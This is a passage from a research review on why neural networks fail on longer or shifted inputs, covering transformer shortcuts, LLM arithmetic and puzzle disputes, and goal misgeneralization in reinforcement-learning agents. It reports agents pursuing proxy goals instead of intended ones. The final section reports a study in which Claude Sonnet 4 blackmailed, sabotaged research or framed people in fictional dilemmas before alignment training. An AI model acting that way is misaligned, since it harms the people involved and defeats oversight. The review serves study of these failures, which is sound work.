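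Even the successful transformers cannot solve connectivity in general, because a two-layer network cannot follow a path of 10 links. Ye and colleagues say that the network learned the algorithm, which is reasonable if the algorithm means following links up to a fixed distance. On longer chains, the network would fail because it has too few layers, so those failures would not be evidence of a degree shortcut.

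### Copying by position or by content

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, studied a choice between two rules that are both perfect on the training data. A special trigger symbol appears twice in each sequence, and the network has to repeat the symbol that followed its first appearance. With `!` as the trigger, the correct answer here is x:

`d k m ! x b r f !`

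One solution is an induction head, an attention mechanism that finds the earlier appearance of the current symbol and copies the symbol that followed it. But in the training data, the number of irrelevant symbols before the first trigger always equals the number between the answer and the second trigger (three in this example). The network can therefore also use a positional shortcut, because if the second trigger is at position *T*, the answer is always at position (*T* + 1)/2. Here *T* is 9, so the answer is at position 5.

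The two rules separate when the gaps are unequal, even if the total length stays the same:

`d ! x k b m r f !`

An induction head still gives x, but the positional shortcut gives b, the symbol at position 5. A longer sequence with equal gaps would not distinguish the two, because a network that had learned the midpoint formula would pass at any length.

Kawata and colleagues analyzed a one-layer transformer after a single large training update to each of its two weight matrices. The updates strengthen both the induction head and the positional shortcut. Sequences with different gap lengths all strengthen the same induction head, but each gap length strengthens a different positional link, such as "from position 9, look at position 5". Training on varied gap lengths therefore spreads the shortcut across many weaker links.

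If *q*(ℓ) is the share of training sequences with gap length ℓ, the relative strength of the strongest positional link is approximately

*R* = max [*q*(ℓ)/ℓ] / sum of all *q*(ℓ)/ℓ

*R* is 1 when every sequence has the same gap length and about 0.27 when gap lengths are spread evenly from 3 to 8. The transformer learns to copy by content if *R* is below a threshold. This threshold falls as the number of different trigger symbols grows, because each trigger needs its own link in the induction head.

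Dividing by ℓ gives short gaps extra influence, so longer training sequences can help more than a wider range. With evenly spread gaps, a range that starts at 1 has to reach 83 to bring *R* below 0.2, but a range that starts at 5 only has to reach 12.

In the experiments, as predicted, accuracy on sequences with unequal gaps rose as the range of training gaps widened. Networks trained on a narrow range often gave the symbol at the midpoint, also as predicted, and they did so less often as the range widened. A three-layer transformer with ordinary training showed the same trend, but the change was less sudden. The proofs cover a much simpler case, in which each position already receives the identity of the previous symbol, which a real transformer has to learn to retrieve.

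### What the training data have to do

At first the three studies seem to give conflicting advice about training data.

| Study | Change to the training data | Effect on the shortcut | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kawata and colleagues | More gap lengths | Divides it into weaker pieces | Copying by content |
| Ye and colleagues | No graphs beyond capacity | Removes examples that only the shortcut gets right | Following links, up to the capacity |
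| Knutson and colleagues | Mazes with loops | Makes it wrong on some examples | Better overall accuracy, worse on larger mazes, no known algorithm |

More variety helped in the first case, less variety helped in the second, and changing the variety in the third fixed one problem but worsened another. So variety alone does not determine whether a network learns the intended algorithm. All three results fit the view that a network learns whichever solution its training examples strengthen most. An example helps if the network can solve it with the intended algorithm and gains little from using the shortcut on it.

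Training examples can help without contradicting the shortcut. In the copying task, the midpoint formula remained correct on every training sequence, but the model still learned the induction head. Contradicting the shortcut is also not always enough. Loops ruled out dead-end filling but did not lead the maze networks to an algorithm that works at larger sizes. It is unknown whether those networks could have represented and learned such an algorithm. For graphs, by contrast, Ye and colleagues had proved, before changing the data, that the intended algorithm was available to their model.

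The graph and copying studies also suggest that training needs demanding examples. In the graph study, the transformers needed graphs at the limit of their capacity, and in the copying study, longer gaps favoured the induction head. But the reasons differ, and each study used small networks on a single task, so the need for demanding examples is only a hypothesis for other tasks.

### Choosing test inputs

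Perfect accuracy on any number of loop-free mazes with the start in a dead end would show that the maze network can solve such mazes, but not whether it finds the shortest path or fills in dead ends.

A better test set varies several features independently. The program that generates the training data can suggest which features to vary, since the network could depend on any setting that stays constant during training. Knutson and colleagues describe the start position as "seemingly inconsequential", and nothing about the known proxy suggested that changing it would cause failures. Changing one feature at a time shows which one causes a failure, and changing several together afterwards can reveal failures that depend on a combination.

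Other inputs should target particular proxies. Two cliques are an obvious test of whether a network uses node degrees, and unequal gaps are an obvious test of whether it uses the midpoint. The tester should also work out in advance which wrong answer the proxy would give. On mazes with loops, the match with dead-end filling showed what the network was doing, whereas a low score alone would have shown only that it failed.

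These tests are fair only if the intended rule determines the right answer on the new inputs. Knutson and colleagues acknowledge that which changes to the test data are reasonable is unclear. Training on loop-free mazes gives a network no reason to prefer the shortest path to any other, so failure on mazes with loops partly reflects missing information. A start with several exits is a fairer test of what the network learned, because the maze still has only one path from start to goal. It also takes much less computing time. Knutson and colleagues could test only 100 mazes of each size because the 99 × 99 mazes took hours to run, while failures with several exits were already common at 9 × 9.

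## Pretrained language models on longer problems

Most of the networks discussed so far were small and were trained from scratch on a single task, so researchers knew the longest input in the training data. Developers first train large language models to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text (pretraining). The models can then be trained further on a narrower task (fine-tuning). A pretrained model might already have procedures that work at any length, and it can write out intermediate steps before it answers. For either reason, the failures of small networks may not apply to large ones.

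### Fine-tuning, size and written steps

In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested whether larger models do better on longer problems. They fine-tuned four of Google's LaMDA language models, with 244 million to 64 billion weights, to compute the parity of strings of up to about 20 bits. The models did very well at those lengths but badly on longer strings, and the largest struggled about as much as the smallest. The results were similar when the models had to find the final value of a variable in a short computer program.

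In another experiment, every string had 30 bits and only the number of 1s varied. A model fine-tuned on strings where 10 to 20 of the bits were 1s made no errors on new strings in that range, but did no better than guessing on strings with fewer or more 1s. It had apparently counted the 1s and learned an answer for each total, like the small parity transformers of Liu and colleagues.

Training the models to write out their steps did not solve the problem. For the string 11011, a model had to write the parity so far after each bit: 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. On longer strings it made mistakes even in the first few steps, which it had practised many times. Each step requires only the previous result and the next bit, but the model has to find those two tokens among all the others. When Anil and colleagues hid all the other tokens at every step, the trained model was perfect on longer strings too.

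Worked examples in the prompt helped more. The researchers rephrased parity as a story about people flipping a coin and showed a LaMDA model with 128 billion weights a few short solutions. Without fine-tuning, the model could often follow the same pattern for 20 flips. Fine-tuning with worked examples in the prompt further improved its results on the coin task, but gave no clear advantage on the program task. Anil and colleagues suggest that the model could already do the coin task before fine-tuning, but had to learn the program task from the short examples.

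### Limits that remain after pretraining

*Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tests whether pretrained models still have the limits that C-RASP predicts for small transformers. In the main task, the prompt contains a string and a query symbol, and the model has to name the query's left or right neighbour in the string. If the string is `k f a m t` and the query is `a`, the left neighbour is `f` and the right neighbour is `m`. When the query appears several times, the task specifies whether to use the first or last appearance. Finding the last one is equivalent to the flip-flop task, which has no C-RASP program.

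They prompted Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, on strings of 10 to 50 symbols. They also fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights on lengths up to 100 and tested it on lengths 101 to 200.

| Task | C-RASP program? | Prompted models | GPT-2 after fine-tuning, on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right neighbour, query appears once | Yes | Fairly good | Perfect |
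| Left neighbour, query appears once | Yes | Worse than right | Perfect |
| Neighbour of first appearance | Yes | Poor | Perfect |
| Neighbour of last appearance | No | Poor | Imperfect |
| Copying forwards, symbols repeat | No | Near perfect | Imperfect |

The theory predicts that models retrieve a symbol's left and right neighbours equally well, but every prompted model did better on the right. Veitsman and colleagues trace this to induction heads, which copy what came after a symbol. These heads are useful for predicting the next token in ordinary text more often than heads that copy what came before a symbol. Disabling the induction heads ruined forward copying and barely affected backward copying, and disabling the backward-copying heads had the opposite effect. Fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened the weaker backward-copying heads. The difficulty with left neighbours therefore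 came from pretraining, not from a limit of the transformer design.

Pretrained models copied text with repeated symbols almost perfectly, although the theory predicts trouble at longer lengths. Veitsman and colleagues then asked models to copy meaningless Latin-style paragraphs of about 500 tokens. Errors nearly always began at a token that is followed by different tokens in different parts of the paragraph, where an induction head has no unique continuation to copy.

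The fine-tuning results fit the theory on every task, but they come from one fairly small model. Veitsman and colleagues also counted only runs that fitted the training data perfectly. They acknowledge that these limits might not matter for a model whose pretraining included very long texts.

### Short steps still have to be found and copied

A transformer that answers immediately has to finish its computation in a fixed number of layers. With a chain of thought, it runs through all its layers again for every token it writes, so a problem with a thousand steps can get a thousand passes. Each pass has to do only one short step, which may be the same however long the problem is. But the model still has to find the inputs to that step in a text that keeps growing, and it often has to copy intermediate results forward. Veitsman and colleagues found that both lookup and copying are unreliable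 in some cases.

Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, designed written steps that rely almost entirely on copying. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, changes one cell of a tape at a time. A Turing Program writes out the whole tape after every step, so each step is a copy of the last one with a small change. In this format, the sum of 257 and 68 looks like this (with spaces added for legibility):

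`257+68 | 25h+6i (1,5) | 2f+g (1,25) | c+^ (0,325) | 325`

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the column being added. In the second block, h and i are 7 and 8, which give a carry of 1 and a last digit of 5. The third block drops that column, so the next two digits to add are again at the ends of their numbers.

Hou and colleagues trained transformers from scratch with a position scheme that restricts some attention heads to the last few tokens. After training on numbers of up to 50 digits, the networks added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy and multiplied 100-digit numbers by one- or three-digit numbers with 97% accuracy. The steps for a 100-digit sum contain about 15,000 symbols, so the copying must have been extremely reliable. Results at longer lengths varied considerably between random seeds.

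They also trained networks on ten random Turing machines. The networks predicted the next step almost perfectly on tapes two to three times longer than those in training, but the researchers did not test whole computations. Their proof that a transformer can run Turing machines this way assumes that no sequence of *n* symbols appears twice, because repetition makes it unclear where to copy from. The researchers supplied the algorithm in every case, so the results show that a transformer can learn to carry out a given procedure on longer inputs, not that it would find one by itself.

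Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues proved a limit on this approach in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026). Earlier work had shown that a transformer with a chain of thought can in principle represent any computation. The chains of thought for which the theory guarantees length generalization are those that follow a C-RASP program and use a fixed set of symbols. Kraus and colleagues showed that these can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class that already contains everything a transformer can do without a chain of thought. Most theorists believe that tracking five objects through rearrangements lies outside TC⁰.

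Parity is inside it, but the format of the steps still matters. In one format with a C-RASP program, the network alternates between writing "even" and "odd" until it has written one more word than there are 1s in the string. For 1101, it writes even, odd, even, odd, and the last word is the answer. The network only has to compare two counts and never has to find the next bit. In tests up to twice the training length, this format worked and a standard running tally failed. (The written tallies that succeeded for Zhou and colleagues only had to extend from 40 bits to 50.)

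The limit disappears if the set of symbols can grow with the problem. Kraus and colleagues give every memory cell its own label, called a signpost, and record only changes of value, such as "cell 7: 0 → 1". If cell 7 starts at 0 and the record contains three changes from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0, the cell must now contain 1. The network can work this out by counting the changes, without finding the latest one. A chain of thought written this way can simulate any Turing machine and still satisfy the theory's conditions for length generalization.

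Signposts extended good performance to about 1.7 times the training length in small transformers trained on up to 30 rearrangements of five objects, and recording changes helped further. These results come from the best three seeds. The same techniques also helped three pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Using ordinary numbers as signposts in the worked examples generally improved the models' answers, especially on longer problems. In a separate test, the models had to give the final values of variables in code without writing any steps. They did much better when comments in the code recorded each change, as in `node_b: 1 -> 0`. But the comments also repeat every new value, so this test does not show that the models were counting changes.

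### How language models add

Addition has an obvious correct algorithm, so researchers have looked for it inside pretrained models. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four models on problems such as "226 − 68 =", where each number is a single token. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (individual units) in each of the later layers were enough to produce most correct answers. The paper matched 91% of these neurons to simple patterns. One neuron, for example, was active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it made all the numbers in that range more likely. The model produces the correct answer because many such neurons each make it slightly more likely.

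Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Disabling all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems that matched its pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had less effect on other problems. The problems the model got wrong matched slightly more heuristics than those it got right, though the researchers had expected fewer. The model failed on them because the neurons gave the right answer less total support.

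*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) instead presents evidence for a version of the clock algorithm, which adds numbers as angles, but notes that a model may use several methods at once. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) lists further evidence for an algorithm, including attention heads that pass on carries in models with about 7 billion weights. The two accounts are partly compatible, since neurons that respond to particular ranges or remainders could be parts of a larger procedure.

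Neither account explains what happens with long numbers. Nikankin and colleagues used only four-token problems with no number above 1,000. A model could use heuristics for each group of three digits and still need a separate way to carry from one group to the next.

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for those carries in Olmo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights. Probes could read the carries from the model's activations. Dalton then tried to change a carry inside the model, which should change one digit of the answer and leave the others unchanged. The best method produced the expected answer in 12.5% of cases, and direct activation patching never did. The model may not use the carries the probes found, or it may store them in a form that these methods cannot edit.

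In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers of equal length, with 100 problems at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Without tools, every model became substantially less accurate as the numbers got longer. Two kinds of error accounted for 92% of the wrong answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 88% of those from Claude Opus 4.1 and 63% of those from GPT-5.

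In the first kind of error, the model shifted one number by a few places before adding. Most of GPT-5's errors were of this kind, and it was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so only numbers of those lengths divide evenly into three-digit tokens.

The second kind is a wrong carry where a column adds up to 9 or 10, the totals on either side of the carry threshold. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that models represent carries as a continuous quantity and round it imprecisely, which would make these two totals the hardest. Bie and colleagues found that such errors were roughly independent. In random sums, about 19% of columns add up to 9 or 10, counting any incoming carry. A model that got 1% of these columns wrong and made no other errors would get about 96% of 20-digit sums right but only 83% of 100-digit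 sums.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short program to do the sum. It still occasionally made mistakes when it didn't use the program or miscopied the result.

### The dispute over puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave puzzles of increasing size to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write long chains of thought. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left together.

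Shojaee and colleagues tested models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on puzzles of increasing size. The models solved small puzzles but almost none beyond a certain size. Near that size, they also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made no difference. The researchers concluded that the models do not develop problem-solving abilities that generalize to larger puzzles.

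Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tests had measured other things. River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution because the boat held only three people, yet models scored zero for failing to solve them. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticized the use of unsolvable puzzles. This flaw invalidates the results for six or more pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves.

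Lawsen also objects that the solutions become too long for models to write out. At about 10 tokens per move, a model limited to 64,000 tokens can write out solutions for at most 12 or 13 disks. But models began to fail at around eight disks, where the solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and argues that models stopped before reaching the limit, citing one that wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. This may explain some failures. However, a model that only stopped early would leave a correct but unfinished list of moves, and Shojaee and colleagues also found wrong moves.

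When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, several models wrote correct ones. The trials were few, and the program is a textbook example that a model could have memorized. This result shows that the models could state the procedure, while the original test measured whether they could carry it out step by step for hundreds of moves.

A small, constant chance of error on each move would explain part of the collapse, but not how steep it was. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which takes 31 moves. If its accuracy there was 95%, independent errors at the same rate would reduce it to about 66% at eight disks and 18% at ten, but the solutions in its chain of thought were almost never right for eight or more disks. It also tended to make its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with ten, which a constant error rate would not predict.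 Something about the larger puzzles made each move less reliable or led the model to abandon the procedure.

### Knowing a procedure and carrying it out

Sinha and colleagues argue that the models in the puzzle tests had the right plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves, but then failed to execute it. Their running-total task, described in the opening section, needs no plan. They tested two possible reasons why accuracy per turn fell as the task went on.

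They edited the conversation record to make a chosen share of the model's earlier totals wrong. They then checked whether the model added the right number at turn 100, whatever total it started from, so that an earlier mistake did not automatically count as a new one. With a fully correct record, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start, which suggests that length itself reduces accuracy. Accuracy fell further when the record contained more errors, so earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. Larger models were no less prone to this.

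This effect can make accuracy drop suddenly at a certain length, which looks much like a shortcut failing. Correcting the record restores much of the accuracy when this effect is the cause, but it would not help a model that had learned the wrong rule.

Models that wrote a chain of thought at each turn were not affected by earlier mistakes and could do far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without a chain of thought, while its reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. An apparent basic limit of language models in one test was thus hundreds of times higher in another, with a newer model and a different way of answering.

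Newer models have since replaced all the leading models from these 2025 tests of sums, puzzles and running totals, so the results do not show how far the strongest models of December 2026 can go without tools. With tools, length is a much smaller obstacle, because a few lines of code can add 100-digit numbers or list all 32,767 moves for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. The model can still write the wrong program, fail to run it or miscopy the result.

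### What counts as longer

Outsiders do not know what most large models were trained on, so they cannot say which problems are longer than any in the training data. A randomly chosen pair of 30-digit numbers is almost certainly new to the model, because there are about 10⁶⁰ such pairs. But the model may have trained on many other 30-digit sums, in which case a correct answer shows ordinary generalization within the training distribution, to new examples of a familiar length.

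Short problems can also be unfamiliar to a model. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. They suggest that River Crossing puzzles with more than two pairs are rare on the web. If so, the failure reflects the puzzle's rarity and provides little evidence about the effect of length.

Fine-tuning on a chosen range of lengths, as Anil and colleagues and Veitsman and colleagues did, only partly solves this problem, because the researchers know the longest example in the fine-tuning data but not in the pretraining data. If the model fails on longer inputs, the result is still informative, because any longer examples in pretraining evidently weren't enough to prevent the failure. Success is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned to handle those lengths before fine-tuning.

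When a model's training data is published, researchers can search it for the problems used in a test. Dalton chose Olmo-3 partly because its developers released a version of the model from each stage of its later training, along with the data. A search of that data found few exact copies of the four-digit and six-digit test sums. The search did not cover the much larger pretraining data. Searching that too could show the longest sums the model had trained on.

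## Goal misgeneralization in agents and language models

To demonstrate goal misgeneralization, an experiment must measure both how well the system achieves the intended goal and how well it achieves another goal it may have learned instead. A language model that miscopies a digit in a long sum fails at the intended goal, but it is not pursuing a different one. The clearest evidence comes from agents trained by reinforcement learning in simple games, where researchers can measure performance on both goals.

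### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues call the reward used in training the intended objective, and the reward an agent later appears to maximize its behavioural objective. To decide whether an agent is competently pursuing a goal, they compare two explanations of its path τ. The first is that the agent is pursuing some goal, and *p*_agt(τ) is the probability of the path on that assumption, averaged over a list of possible goals. The second is that the agent follows a fixed pattern of moves without a goal, and *p*_dev(τ) is the probability of the path on that assumption. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if its reward is low and *p*_agt(τ) is larger than *p*_dev(τ) on average. The researchers checked this definition on constructed paths in a small grid, where each accessible square was a possible goal. A lower number in the middle columns means a better fit.

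| Path | −log *p*_agt | −log *p*_dev | Probability of a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | Over 99.9% |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | Over 99.9% |
| Gets stuck after a change of starting point | 72 | 69 | 7% |
| Reaches the goal from anywhere, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | Over 99.9% |

This calculation is impractical in larger games, so the researchers used simpler counts there. In the coin game from the opening section, they recorded how often the agent died or got stuck, which is a capability failure, and how often it reached the end of the level without the coin. Training levels normally had the coin at the right-hand end, but placing it at random in 2% of them greatly reduced how often the agent finished without it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and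 found that agents trained with the coin at varying positions within the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in the level.

An agent that runs to the end of the level could have learned at least two proxies, such as moving right or reaching the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues separated these two by letting the agent pass through the wall. It kept going right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. However, the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different proxy from the part that chooses actions.

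In another game, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In a second version, the mouse was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, and the training reward did not distinguish between them.

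In the keys-and-chests game, only the numbers of keys and chests changed between training and testing. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display.

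Langosco and colleagues give two conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough for the agent's skills to still work in new conditions, and the reward must have a proxy. Many failures on long inputs do not meet the first condition, because the network's skills fail on those inputs.

### Changing only a number

Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. A system meets the definition if its behaviour in a new situation fits a goal other than the intended one, even though a better prompt or a little more training would be enough for it to achieve the intended goal there. One of their examples is close to a length test, because only the number of unknowns changes.

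They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3. Each example had exactly two unknowns, and the computer in the dialogue asked for their values before giving the answer. At least three rules fit these examples:

| Rule | No unknowns | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask once for each unknown (intended) | 0 questions | 1 | 2 | 3 |
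| Always ask two questions | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ask for each unknown, but always at least once | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Gopher generalized correctly to expressions with one and three unknowns, so it had not simply learned to always ask two questions. When an expression had no unknowns, however, it asked needless questions, even though the prompt described a computer that gives the answer when it knows all the values. Given 6 + 2, for example, it asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 after the user told it that 6 was 6.

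A test with more unknowns than in the examples would have missed this failure, because the inputs that reveal it have fewer unknowns than any example the model had been shown. The model answered 6 + 2 correctly, so it could do the arithmetic. It made mistakes elsewhere, such as answering −4 for 6 + *u* when *u* was −4, but those are capability failures unrelated to the needless questions.

In another experiment, Shah and colleagues trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps and tested them on episodes of 200. The agents moved around a grid collecting apples, worth one point each, while monsters chased them. An agent lost a point whenever a monster caught it. Shields were worth no points, but when a monster ran into a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield were destroyed.

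During the first 25 steps there were almost always monsters, so shields were useful. Later the agents had often destroyed all the monsters. Agents trained on short episodes then shifted partly towards apples, but they kept collecting shields and gathered fewer apples than agents trained on 200 steps. Agents trained on 100 steps had experienced boards without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

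Extra time caused this failure only because it led to boards without monsters. A 25-step episode that started with no monsters should therefore reveal the same preference for shields, just as a short list of consecutive numbers revealed the weakness of the single-stage sorting networks.

A single agent can show both kinds of failure. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had trained alongside an expert bot, which visited coloured spheres in the right order. The agent got stuck when they turned its view upside down. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot and repeatedly collected penalties, although its inputs included the rewards it was receiving. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

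Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, and they note that such examples provide little evidence of how likely it is in practice.

### Training levels that separate the goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines how often training must include situations that separate a proxy goal from the true goal. The paper calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still do badly at the true goal.

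Ordinary training maximizes average reward, so rare levels have little effect on the result. Suppose total reward in a level runs from 0 to 1 and one training level in a thousand is distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the other 999 levels and at most 1 on the distinguishing one, so its average is within 0.001 of the best possible. Training that gets within 0.001 of the best average can therefore produce this agent. If every level is distinguishing after training, the same agent may lose half or more of the available reward.

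The alternative is to minimize regret, the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent gets. An adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. A perfect agent has zero regret on every level. An agent whose worst-case regret is within 0.001 of the minimum therefore loses at most 0.001 on average under any mix of levels, including a mix of only distinguishing levels. This method works without a list of suspected proxies, because the adversary measures regret by the true goal.

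The researchers tested this in three grid games. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner of a maze. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish, and the proxy was to reach the dish. The third was a version of keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested the agents only on distinguishing levels.

Low reward on those levels could mean that the agents had lost their skills, so the researchers also measured proxy return, the total reward an agent would have earned if the proxy had been the real goal. After ordinary training with few levels that distinguished the two goals, agents earned high true reward where the goals agreed and high proxy return where they differed. An agent that had lost its skills would have scored badly on both measures. Unless true reward is also low, high proxy return does not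 show that an agent is pursuing the proxy, since a mouse looking for cheese may pass through the corner on its way.

The share of distinguishing levels that agents need to learn the true goal varies by game. In the coin game, 2% was enough. With ordinary training, agents needed about 10% in the corner and key games and about 1% in the dish game.

Adversarial training usually needed fewer distinguishing levels than ordinary training. The adversarial methods store high-regret levels and reuse them often, and the more advanced one also makes edited copies. In the corner game, each adversarial method produced agents that learned the true goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, a proportion at which ordinary training had failed. When the researchers calculated regret exactly by solving each maze, the editing method resisted goal misgeneralization in all three games, even with one distinguishing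 level in 100,000.

In practice, a method has to estimate regret, for instance by comparing an agent's current reward on a level with the most it has ever earned there. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than ordinary training in the key game. An agent that collects too many keys rarely earns a high reward by chance, so its usual result looks close to the best possible.

The approach also requires distinguishing levels to train on and a correct reward in those levels. In the main experiments, edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so an adversary that started with no distinguishing levels had none to amplify. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could create distinguishing levels, they prevented goal misgeneralization even when the original training levels included none.

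### A plan that fades on large levels

Agents can also fail on larger problems without any sign of a different goal. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a recurrent network by reinforcement learning on 900,000 levels, each a 10 × 10 grid with four boxes.

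The network represents a plan internally. A probe on its activations could predict the direction of a box's move 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When the researchers edited the activations to change a box's planned direction, they could get the agent to follow at least one alternative direction in 82.5% of cases.

The agent also tended to walk in circles near the start of a level, although each step slightly reduces its reward. Two results suggest that it was gaining time to compute rather than pursuing an unintended goal. Making the network wait six steps before moving eliminated about 75% of the early circling, and the plan improved faster during circling than at other times.

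The network's output layer accepts only 10 × 10 grids, so the researchers replaced it with probes that read the next move from the layers below. In one set of levels, this version solved 45% of those no larger than 10 × 10 and 13% of those larger in both directions. The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area of the training levels. On simple but long zigzag levels, it succeeded up to 15 × 15 and failed on everything larger, regardless of how much thinking time it was given.

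In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found the cause by working out how the network plans. The network keeps several internal maps of the board, each associated with a direction. A high value on a square in a "right" map means a box on that square will go right. The network extends these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it if it leads nowhere. When two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

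The network uses the same weights to extend a path anywhere on the board, so the procedure does not depend on the board's size, but the signal weakens with distance. On a 40 × 40 level that the network could not solve, the plan faded after about 10 to 15 squares. If each extension kept 90% of the signal, for example, 35% would remain after ten squares and 1.5% after forty. Training on small boards did not require weights strong enough for longer paths.

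The researchers then multiplied the weights that maintain and update the plan by 1.2, without further training. The plan now reached across the board, and the agent solved the 40 × 40 level and zigzag levels up to 25 × 25. The plan faded again on much larger levels. (The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix reports that 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop.)

This is strong evidence that the network already had a procedure for solving the 40 × 40 level but could not carry it out over that distance. Its plans ran from boxes to targets before and after the repair, and no other goal explains its behavior when it failed.

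The network's behavior does depart slightly from its training reward in another way. The reward penalizes every step, but the network's plan does not represent path length. The network tends to pick whichever path connects first, which is usually the shorter one. To test whether length itself mattered, Taufeeque and colleagues planted partly finished paths of 13 and 7 squares in the network's memory, each two squares from completion, and the network chose the longer one. They describe this difference as benign, and it did not cause the failure on the large level.

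They also argue that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The 2024 study drew a more cautious conclusion because it found no sign that the network compared the values of several plans before choosing one.

### How alignment training generalizes

Developers train language models to behave well in some situations and hope that they will also behave well in others. Researchers can check whether they do by training a model on one kind of situation and testing it on another.

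Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced misconduct on the test only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also gave ethical reasons for the good behaviour, misconduct fell to about 3%, and a larger data set of such responses reduced it to about 1%.

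This training did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits. A data set in which users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas produced the same improvement on the test with about 1/28 as much text. The resulting model also had the best overall score in the audits, although none of the training conversations put the AI itself in a dilemma.

The test-like examples fit two rules, "act ethically" and "behave well in scenarios that look like these", much as the short bracket strings did. The audits include situations where these two rules can lead to different behaviour. But a poor audit result does not show that a model learned the narrower rule, because many other rules would also produce bad behaviour in those situations.

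The blackmail is competent and serves the goal the scenario gives the AI, but Kutasov and colleagues favour a different explanation. Nearly all of the safety training for that generation of Claude consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining and continued the scenario as if it were a dramatic story about an AI. Two findings support this. Misconduct was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misconduct, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

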